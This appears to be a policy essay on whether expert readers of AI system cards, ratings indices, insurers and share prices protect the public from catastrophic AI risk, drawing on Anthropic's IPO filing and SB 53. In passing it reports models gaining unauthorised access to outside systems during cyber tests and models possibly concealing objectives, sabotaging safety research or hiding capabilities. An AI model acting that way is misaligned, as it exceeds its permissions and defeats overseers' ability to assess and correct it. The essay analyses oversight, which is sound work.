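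Language models may change who can read a long filing. Comparing two annual reports of 44,000 words used to take hours or specialised software, and a chatbot can now do it in moments. If enough investors use chatbots this way, the mispricing that *Lazy Prices* found should shrink. But professionals have moved first. An investment-industry commentary that promotes its writers' own method (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that researchers now use these models to build new measures from the text of annual reports, while the main commercial use of language software is still trading on news within hours or days. The commentary is evidence of what the software can extract for a fund, but not of whether lay investors pay fairer prices as a result.

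Companies also adapt to their readers. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* that companies whose filings attract more machine downloads make those filings easier for software to process and avoid words that algorithms treat as negative. A lay investor who asks a chatbot to summarise a report may therefore get a summary of text already adjusted for machines.

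### The comparison with no disclosure

Defenders of securities law can accept most of this evidence and still argue that it uses the wrong standard, because prices only have to be more accurate than they would be if companies could keep quiet. In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules to many companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges. Di Maggio and Pagano cite a study by Greenstone and others which found that these companies' shares then earned about 3.5% more than expected over ten weeks. Investors apparently thought the new rules made the shares worth more. Stricter disclosure standards also tend to go with cheaper finance for companies, though countries and companies with strict standards differ in other ways too.

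The defenders also argue that markets correct their mistakes. In *Lazy Prices*, share prices did adjust, usually within six to eighteen months, and a fund could profit by reading more carefully than its rivals. Lay investors who hold a broad fund can tolerate such errors in the meantime, since they still earn roughly the market return.

This is a good answer for long-term, diversified investors, but a weaker one for people who hold only a few stocks, including many employees with stock in their own company. It also depends on events revealing the truth without too much harm. The share price took about two months to reflect Baxter's warning. The mortgage securities traded privately and seldom, which is partly why the errors in their ratings lasted for years, until a financial crisis corrected them.

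### When the expert route works

Careful reading does make a difference when it happens. Cohen and colleagues used the SEC's download records to count how many readers downloaded a company's previous annual report along with the new one, presumably to compare them. Where more readers did this, the price reacted sooner and the later mispricing was smaller. On one measure, a typical increase in such readers reduced the mispricing by about 22%, though the result was statistically significant for only two of the four measures. The mispricing was also concentrated in the two-thirds of reports that did not use phrases such as "compared to last year". A company can therefore help even expert readers by pointing out what has changed, and an AI company could do this by listing the changes since its last system card.

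The expert readers also need to be independent of the company and numerous enough to compete with each other. Ten analysts following one company gave investors some protection, even though many had conflicts of interest. A single rating agency paid by the seller gave much less, despite its technical skill and access to the loan data.

Somebody must also have a reason to act on what the experts find. The stock market provides one automatically, since anyone who spots an overpriced share can profit by selling it or betting against it. EntreMed shows that the chance of profit may not be enough when trading is risky, and in other fields an expert may earn nothing by being right.

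Finally, people who rely on experts must be able to bear the mistakes that get through. An investor in a broad fund can wait two months for Baxter's share price to reflect its annual report, but someone who put her savings into Baxter in March 2010 could not, even though the warning had been on the SEC's website since February.

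## What could do the work of a share price for AI risk

A share price protects investors who read no disclosures, because they trade at a price that reflects what experts have learned. Someone who might catch an engineered disease makes no such trade, so something else has to turn what experts learn from a system card into protection for her. The obvious candidate is the value of the AI companies themselves, especially now that the public can buy shares in Anthropic.

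### How much of a catastrophe shareholders can lose

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts, so they can lose at most the $1 trillion their shares are worth, and their expected loss is $10 billion. Even if every investor understood the system card perfectly, the company's value would fall by only about $10 billion, or 1% of the expected harm.

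A higher probability of disaster wouldn't change that fraction, which is the company's value divided by the harm. If the chance were 2%, the expected harm would be $2 trillion and the shareholders' expected loss $20 billion, which is still 1%. A share price therefore works much better for harms that a company could afford to pay for. A 1% chance of a $50 billion court judgment would lower the company's value by the full expected cost, $500 million. SB 53 counts a billion dollars of damage as catastrophic, and a trillion-dollar company's share price could reflect harm on that scale if courts made the company pay.

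Because of this gap, a company can have reason to skip a safeguard that is worth its cost to the world. A safeguard that removed the 1% risk entirely for $50 billion would cost a twentieth of the expected harm, but it would leave shareholders $40 billion worse off. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that AI companies keep the gains from developing frontier models but leave the costs of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about what to release.

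If Anthropic killed everyone, its shares and bonds would perform identically, as thezvi observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Every other investment would perform the same way, so an investor who fears extinction has no financial reason to prefer another company's shares.

Some dangers could even push the share price up. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total output by half but leaves the typical household a quarter poorer. AI companies do very well from the leap, so their shares work like insurance against becoming poorer, and people pay extra for them. With a 1% chance of such a leap in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares. A risk of extinction shrinks this premium. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper, and Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, warns that one of its later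 propositions is wrong as written. The model shows that a rising price needn't mean investors expect AI to be good for people, but it isn't evidence of why AI shares are expensive.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement with the SEC on 26 October 2026, with 93 of its 335 pages devoted to risk factors. That section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It also said that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

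The filing came with some of the supports that Cox described and that system cards lack. Investors had more than three weeks to read it before trading began, and they can sue if it contains a material falsehood. But Anthropic wrote it for people who might lose money. The State of AI, a newsletter, had predicted that the company would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, because securities law is based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial.

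In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". Investors are right to count a strict new safety law as a risk, but the same law might give people exposed to the model the protection they need. The share price could therefore fall on news that those people were about to be better protected.

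Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares reached almost $115 and closed at $97.17, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. The rise doesn't prove that investors ignored the warnings, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

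The first day of trading shows how hard it would be to spot a warning in the share price. An extra 1% chance of a disaster that wiped out Anthropic would take about 83 cents off an $83 share. The share fell about $18 between that day's high and its close.

Share prices in the wider market show little sign of catastrophic risk either. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk, then measured how strongly American companies' shares moved with each type of news and whether investors earned more for holding the sensitive ones. Investors reliably earned more only for shares sensitive to news classed as misinformation, by about half a percent a month. News in that category peaked mainly when newspapers were covering AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen suggests that investors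 cared about regulation. News about malicious use had no reliable effect, and the articles yielded no usable measure for failures of AI systems. Shen tested whether investors demand extra return for bearing a risk, not whether a share price falls when a company discloses a danger. The study also covers years before Anthropic's shares were on the market.

A more basic problem is that even a perfect share price would protect only the people who buy shares. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). If the price fully reflected the danger from Anthropic's models, those investors would get a discount for their financial risk, but people without shares would face the same danger from the models and get nothing.

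A falling share price could still help the neighbours if it forced the company to be more careful, but outside shareholders have little power to insist on this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' interests against those of people whom its conduct materially affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. The share price would then be lower because Anthropic takes the people at risk into account. Under Delaware law, those people can't sue to enforce the duty unless they are shareholders with a large enough stake.

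Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to train and release models and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make this promise easier to keep, but the public is then relying on the founders' word for protection, with little help from the share price.

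OpenAI has no public share price. It confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June 2026. A confidential filing lets a company prepare to sell shares without publishing its risk disclosures, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, an analyst who finds something alarming in the Astra card can't respond by selling OpenAI shares on the stock exchange.

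### Insurers

Insurers have a better reason than shareholders to care about harm to strangers, because they pay the strangers' claims. An insurer could read a system card, charge more for a model with weak safeguards and refuse to cover one released recklessly. The developer would then save money by being careful, and people who had never heard of the policy would be safer. This has worked for other technologies. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered, which presumably saved the lives of factory workers who knew nothing about boilers.

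For this to work with AI, the law has to make developers liable for the harm, and insurers have to be able to estimate it. Even then, an insurer has no financial stake in harm above the policy limit. If the company in the earlier example bought $10 billion of cover, its insurer would expect to pay out 1% of that, or $100 million. The premium would reflect a hundredth as much of the expected harm as the share price does.

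Anthropic has told investors that it may not be able to get enough insurance at any price. It warns that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to match the exposure, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that the company also describes insurance for AI risks as a young market in which some coverage may be unavailable on reasonable terms, or at all.

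An insurer's refusal to cover a model would protect the public if companies couldn't release models without insurance, much as drivers in most places can't legally drive without it. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to carry insurance. If insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks from their policies, a developer can still release its model, and it may not be able to afford to compensate the people harmed.

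Insurance might still help indirectly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that commercial insurance cannot cover human extinction, but argues that measures against lesser catastrophes should also reduce the greatest risks, to the extent that the two are correlated. This is plausible for a safeguard such as better control over autonomous agents, which could prevent both an expensive cyberattack and a much worse catastrophe. It is less plausible for pathogens, because an insurer that mostly pays claims for data breaches has little reason to study how a model answers questions about laboratory technique.

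### Business and government customers

Large customers can also put pressure on a developer. Anthropic earns much of its revenue from a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and acknowledges that its finances could suffer if even one of them bought less. If Microsoft's security staff disliked what they read in a system card, Anthropic would presumably listen. But Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, so it gains when the company grows.

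A customer's caution protects other people only if the developer changes the model for everyone. Often the developer doesn't need to, because the customer can protect itself with a contract. A hospital might insist that Anthropic delete its patients' records and pay for any leak, but that wouldn't help someone worried about pathogens. thezvi's account of Anthropic's weak third quarter suggests that customers care about problems that affect their own work. Revenue grew by 45% in three months, which was slow for the company, and thezvi blames data-retention problems with one model, dissatisfaction with several others and a strong rival in Astra.

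In the most prominent government purchasing decision so far, the United States punished a company for restricting its product. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

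The government can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Either way, the dispute was about what the government could do with the models, and no disclosure in a system card prompted it. A buyer that uses its power to get fewer restrictions does not put the same pressure on a company as an analyst who sells its shares on bad news.

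### Ratings and attorneys general

A public rating condenses a long document into a grade, and several organisations now grade AI companies on safety. A grade helps people who look it up, but it matters for everybody else only if somebody with power over the company acts on it.

Anthropic's bonds already have a rating with consequences of this kind. According to thezvi, they are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Many pension funds and insurers face limits on how much debt they can hold below that grade. These limits protect savers who have never heard of bond ratings, and they mean that a single notch can affect what a company pays to borrow. But the rating only measures whether Anthropic is likely to repay its lenders, which a very dangerous company could still do.

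A safety grade could put similar pressure on AI companies if, for example, a government refused to buy models from any developer that scored below a certain level. The government would then rely heavily on the graders, as investors in mortgage securities relied on credit rating agencies that the sellers paid.

Attorneys general can act for people who have read nothing about a risk, because they don't need each person to complain. The best precedent is the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which the largest American cigarette companies agreed with the attorneys general of 46 states to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and give up billboard advertising. The companies raised their prices to cover the cost, and some people probably smoked less as a result without ever reading about lung cancer. But the settlement came more than forty years after researchers had strong evidence of the danger. The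 states based their claims largely on what they had already spent treating sick smokers, and suing after the harm is a poor way to deal with a risk like a pandemic.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general act earlier, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every twelve minutes (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The publicity from a case might worry the company more than the fine.

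The Paypers lists Florida's complaint against OpenAI among the legal proceedings that investors are expected to examine. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If a court ordered a developer to change its safeguards, everyone exposed to its models would benefit. If it only awarded damages to the plaintiffs, other people would benefit only if the cost made the company more careful.

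### Exit and regulation

A share price responds to bad news only because investors can sell, and people exposed to a catastrophic AI risk have no equivalent. A shareholder who decides that Anthropic's models are too dangerous can cancel his Claude subscription and sell his shares to someone who accepts the financial risk at an agreed price. But he can't transfer his risk of catching an engineered disease to anyone else, and a stranger can still use Claude to attack the hospital where he is a patient.

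Defenders of the expert route can reply that this is why regulation is better than a price. If nobody can leave, the danger itself has to be reduced, and a rule that makes a company fix its model protects everyone.

The oral polio vaccine that paralysed Glynn Davis and infected Anita Reyes is an example. By the 1990s, the live virus in the vaccine was causing about eight cases of paralysis a year in the United States, where polio no longer spread naturally. A committee of medical experts weighed this against the vaccine's advantages, and in 2000 the country switched to a vaccine made from killed virus, which can't cause the disease. The switch protected people better than warnings could have, because it didn't depend on parents reading a package insert or finding a doctor who had.

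This is the best argument for informing experts because, unlike the argument from share prices, it addresses the harm to the people at risk. But it depends on several conditions that a market price doesn't. Officials had counted cases of polio caused by the vaccine for decades and had a safer vaccine. For an AI catastrophe there may be no earlier cases to count, so a regulator has to judge from test results like Astra's biology scores, which even specialists find hard to interpret.

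The regulator also has to learn of the danger in time, which a card published on release day doesn't allow, and have the power to act. SB 53, which followed an expert study, mainly holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, so a company that promises little can comply while exposing the public to great risk. A strict rule in one country also does little to protect people there if a developer elsewhere can release an equally dangerous model.

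Finally, whoever has the power to act must want to use it. Analysts can profit from acting on bad news, but an official who delays a popular model gets complaints from the company and its customers. If no disaster follows, she can't prove that she prevented one. Her best support would come from voters who wanted the protection, but they are unlikely to ask for it if nobody has told them about the danger.

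## Who reads AI system cards, and what their reading has changed

Officials and voters can act on a danger described in a system card only if someone has found it there. In Kelly and Ljungqvist's stock market study, the average company had more than ten analysts reading its disclosures. AI companies have far fewer regular outside readers, and few of them do this work full time.

### The regular readers

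Academics have done the most systematic reading. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their main models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI models to do similar scoring on the documentation of 50 other models, at a total cost of less than $3.

Two non-profits rate how well AI companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out twice a year and grades each company from A+ to F. SaferAI focuses on companies' safety frameworks, and its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

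Other readers work alone or in small groups. In *AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman, who had no funding or staff, graded the leading companies and argued in June 2025 that their evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews individual cards at length in his newsletter. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for broken promises.

| Reader | People | What they covered | Latest known work |
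|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 8 authors | 13 companies, 100 indicators | December 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | 7 reviewers, plus staff | 9 companies, 37 indicators | July 2026 |
| Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | 6 authors | 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | Study December 2025, ratings July 2026 |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 3 authors, plus AI models | 50 models | December 2025 |
| Stein-Perlman | 1 | Leading companies | September 2025 |
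| Zvi Mowshowitz | 1 | Individual cards | 2026 |
| The Midas Project | Small group | Individual releases | February 2026 |

That makes 26 people, plus the staff of The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Evaluators such as METR, government institutes and specialist reviewers such as MCNAIR read cards too, but usually to examine one model or one claim.

These readers are also less independent of each other than the table suggests. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, though the institute's own panel did the grading. For safety research it used Stein-Perlman's list. He last updated his site in September 2025, so the institute added later research itself. Mamirov and colleagues used an earlier edition of the Transparency Index as a reference point. If SaferAI overlooked a clause in a framework, the institute's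 reviewers could easily miss it too.

Most of these assessments come out late. Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025 but published in December, when several companies already had newer ones. The Future of Life Institute is faster. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and published in July, but it can't cover the Astra card, which came out in September, until its next edition. Only the newsletter writers and watchdogs regularly respond within days, while people are still deciding whether to use a new model.

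### How an index turns a document into a score

The Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

A company earns one indicator's point if it tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Astra's card would presumably earn that point. Another indicator covers whether outsiders could repeat the risk tests using code and prompts the company has published. A company would lose that point by keeping its biology questions secret, even if publishing them might help someone make a pathogen.

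Neither point depends on how dangerous the model is, so a company that clearly reports a frightening result scores as well as one that clearly reports a reassuring result. This is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, and a reader who sees only the score learns nothing about the model's biology results.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 questions, and seven agreed. The researchers then compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers separately scored every answer, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion.

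Each company then saw its provisional scores and had a week to respond. Many exchanged long emails with the researchers or arranged meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The researchers still decided each score and recorded their reasons.

The average final score was 40.69, and almost a quarter of it came from the exchange with the companies. An outside expert with only the published documents would have rated the companies lower, either because the information was hard to find or because the company had not yet disclosed it.

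IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in the middle group, which averaged 36. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed especially little about what goes into their models, each earning at most three of the 34 points.

### Grades that depend on judgment

The Future of Life Institute asks experts whether a company's practices are good enough, which is closer to what a worried member of the public wants to know. Its staff collect evidence on each indicator from system cards, research papers, news reports and a company survey. Seven reviewers then grade the companies in the areas they know best, deciding for themselves which indicators matter most. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each of six areas, then averages the six area grades to get a company's overall grade.

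In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade differs between the scorecard and a passage in the same report, with a C in one and a C+ in the other. Its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that the report's scale assigns to a C+.

The results of a company's dangerous-capability tests count mainly toward its grade for risk assessment, one of the six areas. Anthropic got a C+ there and 2.66 overall. An F in risk assessment, with its other grades unchanged, would have lowered its overall score to about 2.28, level with OpenAI's second-place score. So someone who sees only the overall grade can't tell whether the company tested its models well.

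The reviewers' comments are more informative. They noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they assessed. Such a trial tests whether people do better at something dangerous with a model's help than without it. The reviewers also noted that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. According to OpenAI, outside testers finished their work only after the company was already using the model widely internally. A lay person could understand all of this if someone told her.

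The institute doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, though, so readers can't see much of the disagreement that Goldman thought a novice should look for when deciding which experts to trust. The institute also says it can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company could therefore get a better grade by misreporting a test.

Ratings of the same company can vary widely with the method used. xAI came joint last in the Transparency Index and got an F from the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. But Mamirov and colleagues scored it at about 80%, among the best companies. This is partly because they looked at different models and gave safety sections more weight than the Transparency Index does. They also used a simpler measure, in which three AI models searched for information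 on each topic and labelled it as detailed, mentioned or absent by majority vote. A card can therefore score well by describing a weak test in detail.

### How long the reading takes

System cards are long, but a person can read one in a few hours. At 200 words a minute, Astra's 40,000 words take three hours and 20 minutes. Anthropic's cards can be longer. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has 212 pages. Assuming 300 words a page, to allow for the charts and tables, that is about 64,000 words, which would take a little over five hours.

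OpenAI published the Astra card in September, and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5. If the Claude card was as long as its February predecessor, a specialist could read both in about nine hours. Other releases add more reading, but ten 212-page cards would take only 53 hours, less than a week and a half of full-time work.

Checking the cards' claims takes much longer than reading them. If two people each answered the Transparency Index's 100 questions about a card, at 15 minutes a question, they would need 50 hours in total, about ten times as long as one person needs to read a long card. Ten cards would take 500 hours, or a month of full-time work for three people. Wan and colleagues spent a year on 13 companies, but that included designing new questions and negotiating with the companies.

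A small, permanent staff could therefore keep up with the leading companies. But most of the 26 people have other jobs, and few of them could assess every part of a card. The institute's seven reviewers include eminent computer scientists and governance specialists, but none of their biographies in the index mentions biosecurity. They can notice that a company ran no human trials, but are less likely to notice that a laboratory question is too easy or that a refusal-adjusted score hides something important. MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's judgement about new biological weapons is closer to the scrutiny needed, but it covered only one judgement about one model.

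AI models can do some of the searching. Wan and colleagues built an agent on Claude and gave it the same job as their researchers for the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, it missed information the researchers had found on eight of the 100 indicators, but found more than they had on 13. It did best with facts scattered across many web pages and worst where it had to read a few documents closely. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts still had to check everything.

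That experiment is also good evidence that careful readers overlook things in public documents. The researchers had spent weeks on the search and knew what they were looking for, but they missed something on at least eight indicators for every company. Most of what they missed concerned how people use the models and what the companies' policies allow, so missing it was probably less serious than missing a warning about pathogens. But missed warnings are hard to count, because a warning that nobody notices produces no complaint or news story.

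Readers can't find some errors from a system card alone. Without the underlying results, an outsider would have had little chance of spotting the errors in the health scores that OpenAI later corrected in the Astra card.

### A missing card and a letter from Parliament

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its usual name for a system card. The year before, at an international AI summit in Seoul, it had signed commitments to be open about how it managed severe risks. Journalists and researchers soon pointed out that the card was missing. Google said the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. About three weeks after the release, it published a six-page card, which critics found thin, followed by a fuller version later in April.

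In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

The complaints in the spring may have made Google publish sooner, but it had already said it would publish something. The letter can't have prompted the card, because it came months later. By December, the documentation for Google's next major model, Gemini 3, had detailed sections on safety evaluation and frontier risks, according to Mamirov and colleagues. Both the criticism and upcoming laws in Europe and California may have contributed to that.

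The episode shows how a complaint can get from specialists to legislators. But this complaint was unusually easy to pass on, because nobody needs training to see that a document is missing. If Google had published a long card on the first day with a serious weakness in its biology tests, 60 parliamentarians would have been much less likely to write about it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

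The Midas Project had to read more closely to make its complaint against OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. Within a week, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

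Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the group had misread it. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, as it had explained in the system card. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

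The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world's rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. (Encode's president is one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index, another sign of how few people do this reading.)

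OpenAI's defence has some merit if the framework was unclear, since a company shouldn't be punished for breaking a rule it could reasonably read another way. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and if it can settle the rule's meaning in a card published with the model, outsiders can't use the framework to predict much about what the company will do.

Stelling and colleagues had described this problem two months earlier. They found that frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%. They also noted that what would legally count as a violation under SB 53 remained unclear.

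California's attorney general could settle the question, but his office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating, so the public couldn't tell whether the state was doing anything about the complaint. The complaint did lead to a public explanation from OpenAI and a news story in *Fortune*. The expert route also began as it is supposed to, because within days a small group had compared two long documents and raised a specific legal question that few members of the public could have raised themselves.

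### Slower effects on companies and laws

The Transparency Index provides the best evidence that reading can change what companies publish. For its 2024 edition, companies each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some built internal procedures for answering the index's questions. Wan and colleagues also report that the first edition, in 2023, influenced the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and a bill in Congress. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's lead authors, later helped lead the California study that preceded SB 53.

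These effects can benefit people who have never heard of the index. If a law makes every large developer publish its risk assessments, a reader may find a danger that would otherwise have stayed secret. But Wan and colleagues are judging the influence of their own work, and legislators had many other reasons to want transparency.

Companies have also become less cooperative. Fourteen submitted reports for the 2024 edition, but only seven did for 2025. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, though this exaggerates the change because the researchers also assessed different companies, added 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. Still, some companies did stop providing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much energy it used to train its model, but it didn't do so in 2025. xAI ignored the Future of Life Institute's latest survey after answering all the previous ones.

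A bad rating puts little pressure on a company that is willing to look secretive. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have no strong reason to reach the top. The five ranked developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is a more recent test of whether such findings reach a wider audience. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put this finding in its headline, describing in plain language a change that had been buried in several long policy documents. The institute's own newsletter has more than 70,000 subscribers, according to its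 *Wrapping up 2025* (2025).

It is harder to show that the index made companies safer. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Experts noticed that Anthropic and Google had weakened their promises and told the public, but the reviewers could only ask the companies to restore them.

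### Developers with few expert readers

Almost all of this attention goes to companies that are already famous. The Future of Life Institute chooses most of the nine companies it assesses from a public ranking of the most capable models. Wan and colleagues tried to cover more, but ten of the 23 companies they contacted did not take part and were not scored. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy to prepare a report.

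Thousands of other developers publish models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from the site. More than 90% described how the model was built and how well it performed, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often very briefly. The cards had no common layout, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings.

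An earlier study cited by Mamirov and colleagues analysed 32,000 model cards by computer. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person about three years of full-time work. Most of these models are small or are minor variations on other people's models, so reading every card would be a poor use of an expert's time, but it is hard to know which few deserve a closer look.

Automated scoring can help with that, because it costs less than six cents a model. Mamirov and colleagues found that the developers of their 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for describing tests of deceptive behaviour, and 116 of the 200 for child safety. A regulator could use this kind of scoring to find developers that had published nothing on a serious danger and ask them why. It would be less useful against a developer that had published a confident but mistaken claim.

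Cox wanted official review to protect investors in small companies that analysts ignore, but SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the developers with the most revenue. That is sensible as long as the most dangerous models come from rich companies. But a small developer can download a powerful model that another company has released publicly and remove its safeguards. Once others have copied the result, the developer can't recall it, so an expert who reads the card months later can't stop it from spreading.

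## How far expert readers depend on the AI companies

Anyone can read a system card, but an expert who wants to check its accuracy usually needs the company to let her use the model, inspect internal records or question staff. A few outsiders now get this kind of access. The companies decide who gets it and set most of the terms.

### Reading a claim and checking it

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, mainly because the model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. An expert can assess that reasoning from the text alone. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that AI could be dangerous before it replaced researchers completely. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the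 results, research could speed up enormously even if people still chose its direction.

The evidence was much harder to check. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they no longer revealed its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. It disclosed in the system card that five had at first given less reassuring answers. It had contacted them and concluded that they had changed their minds or had been thinking of a different threshold.

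METR asked about those conversations and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this as a no, and readers of the published documents could not have found the error. Even METR received only summaries of the conversations.

METR also saw the survey questions. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of matching an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic could therefore have reported the same result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at one in a thousand. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests and the model's record in public use suggested that the risk was very low.

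Sometimes the company itself doesn't know the relevant fact. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, and then revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders could not have discovered the gap even by reading every earlier document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) was pleased that the company had revealed so much that it could have withheld, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers without inside access have to presume this about every system card.

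### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

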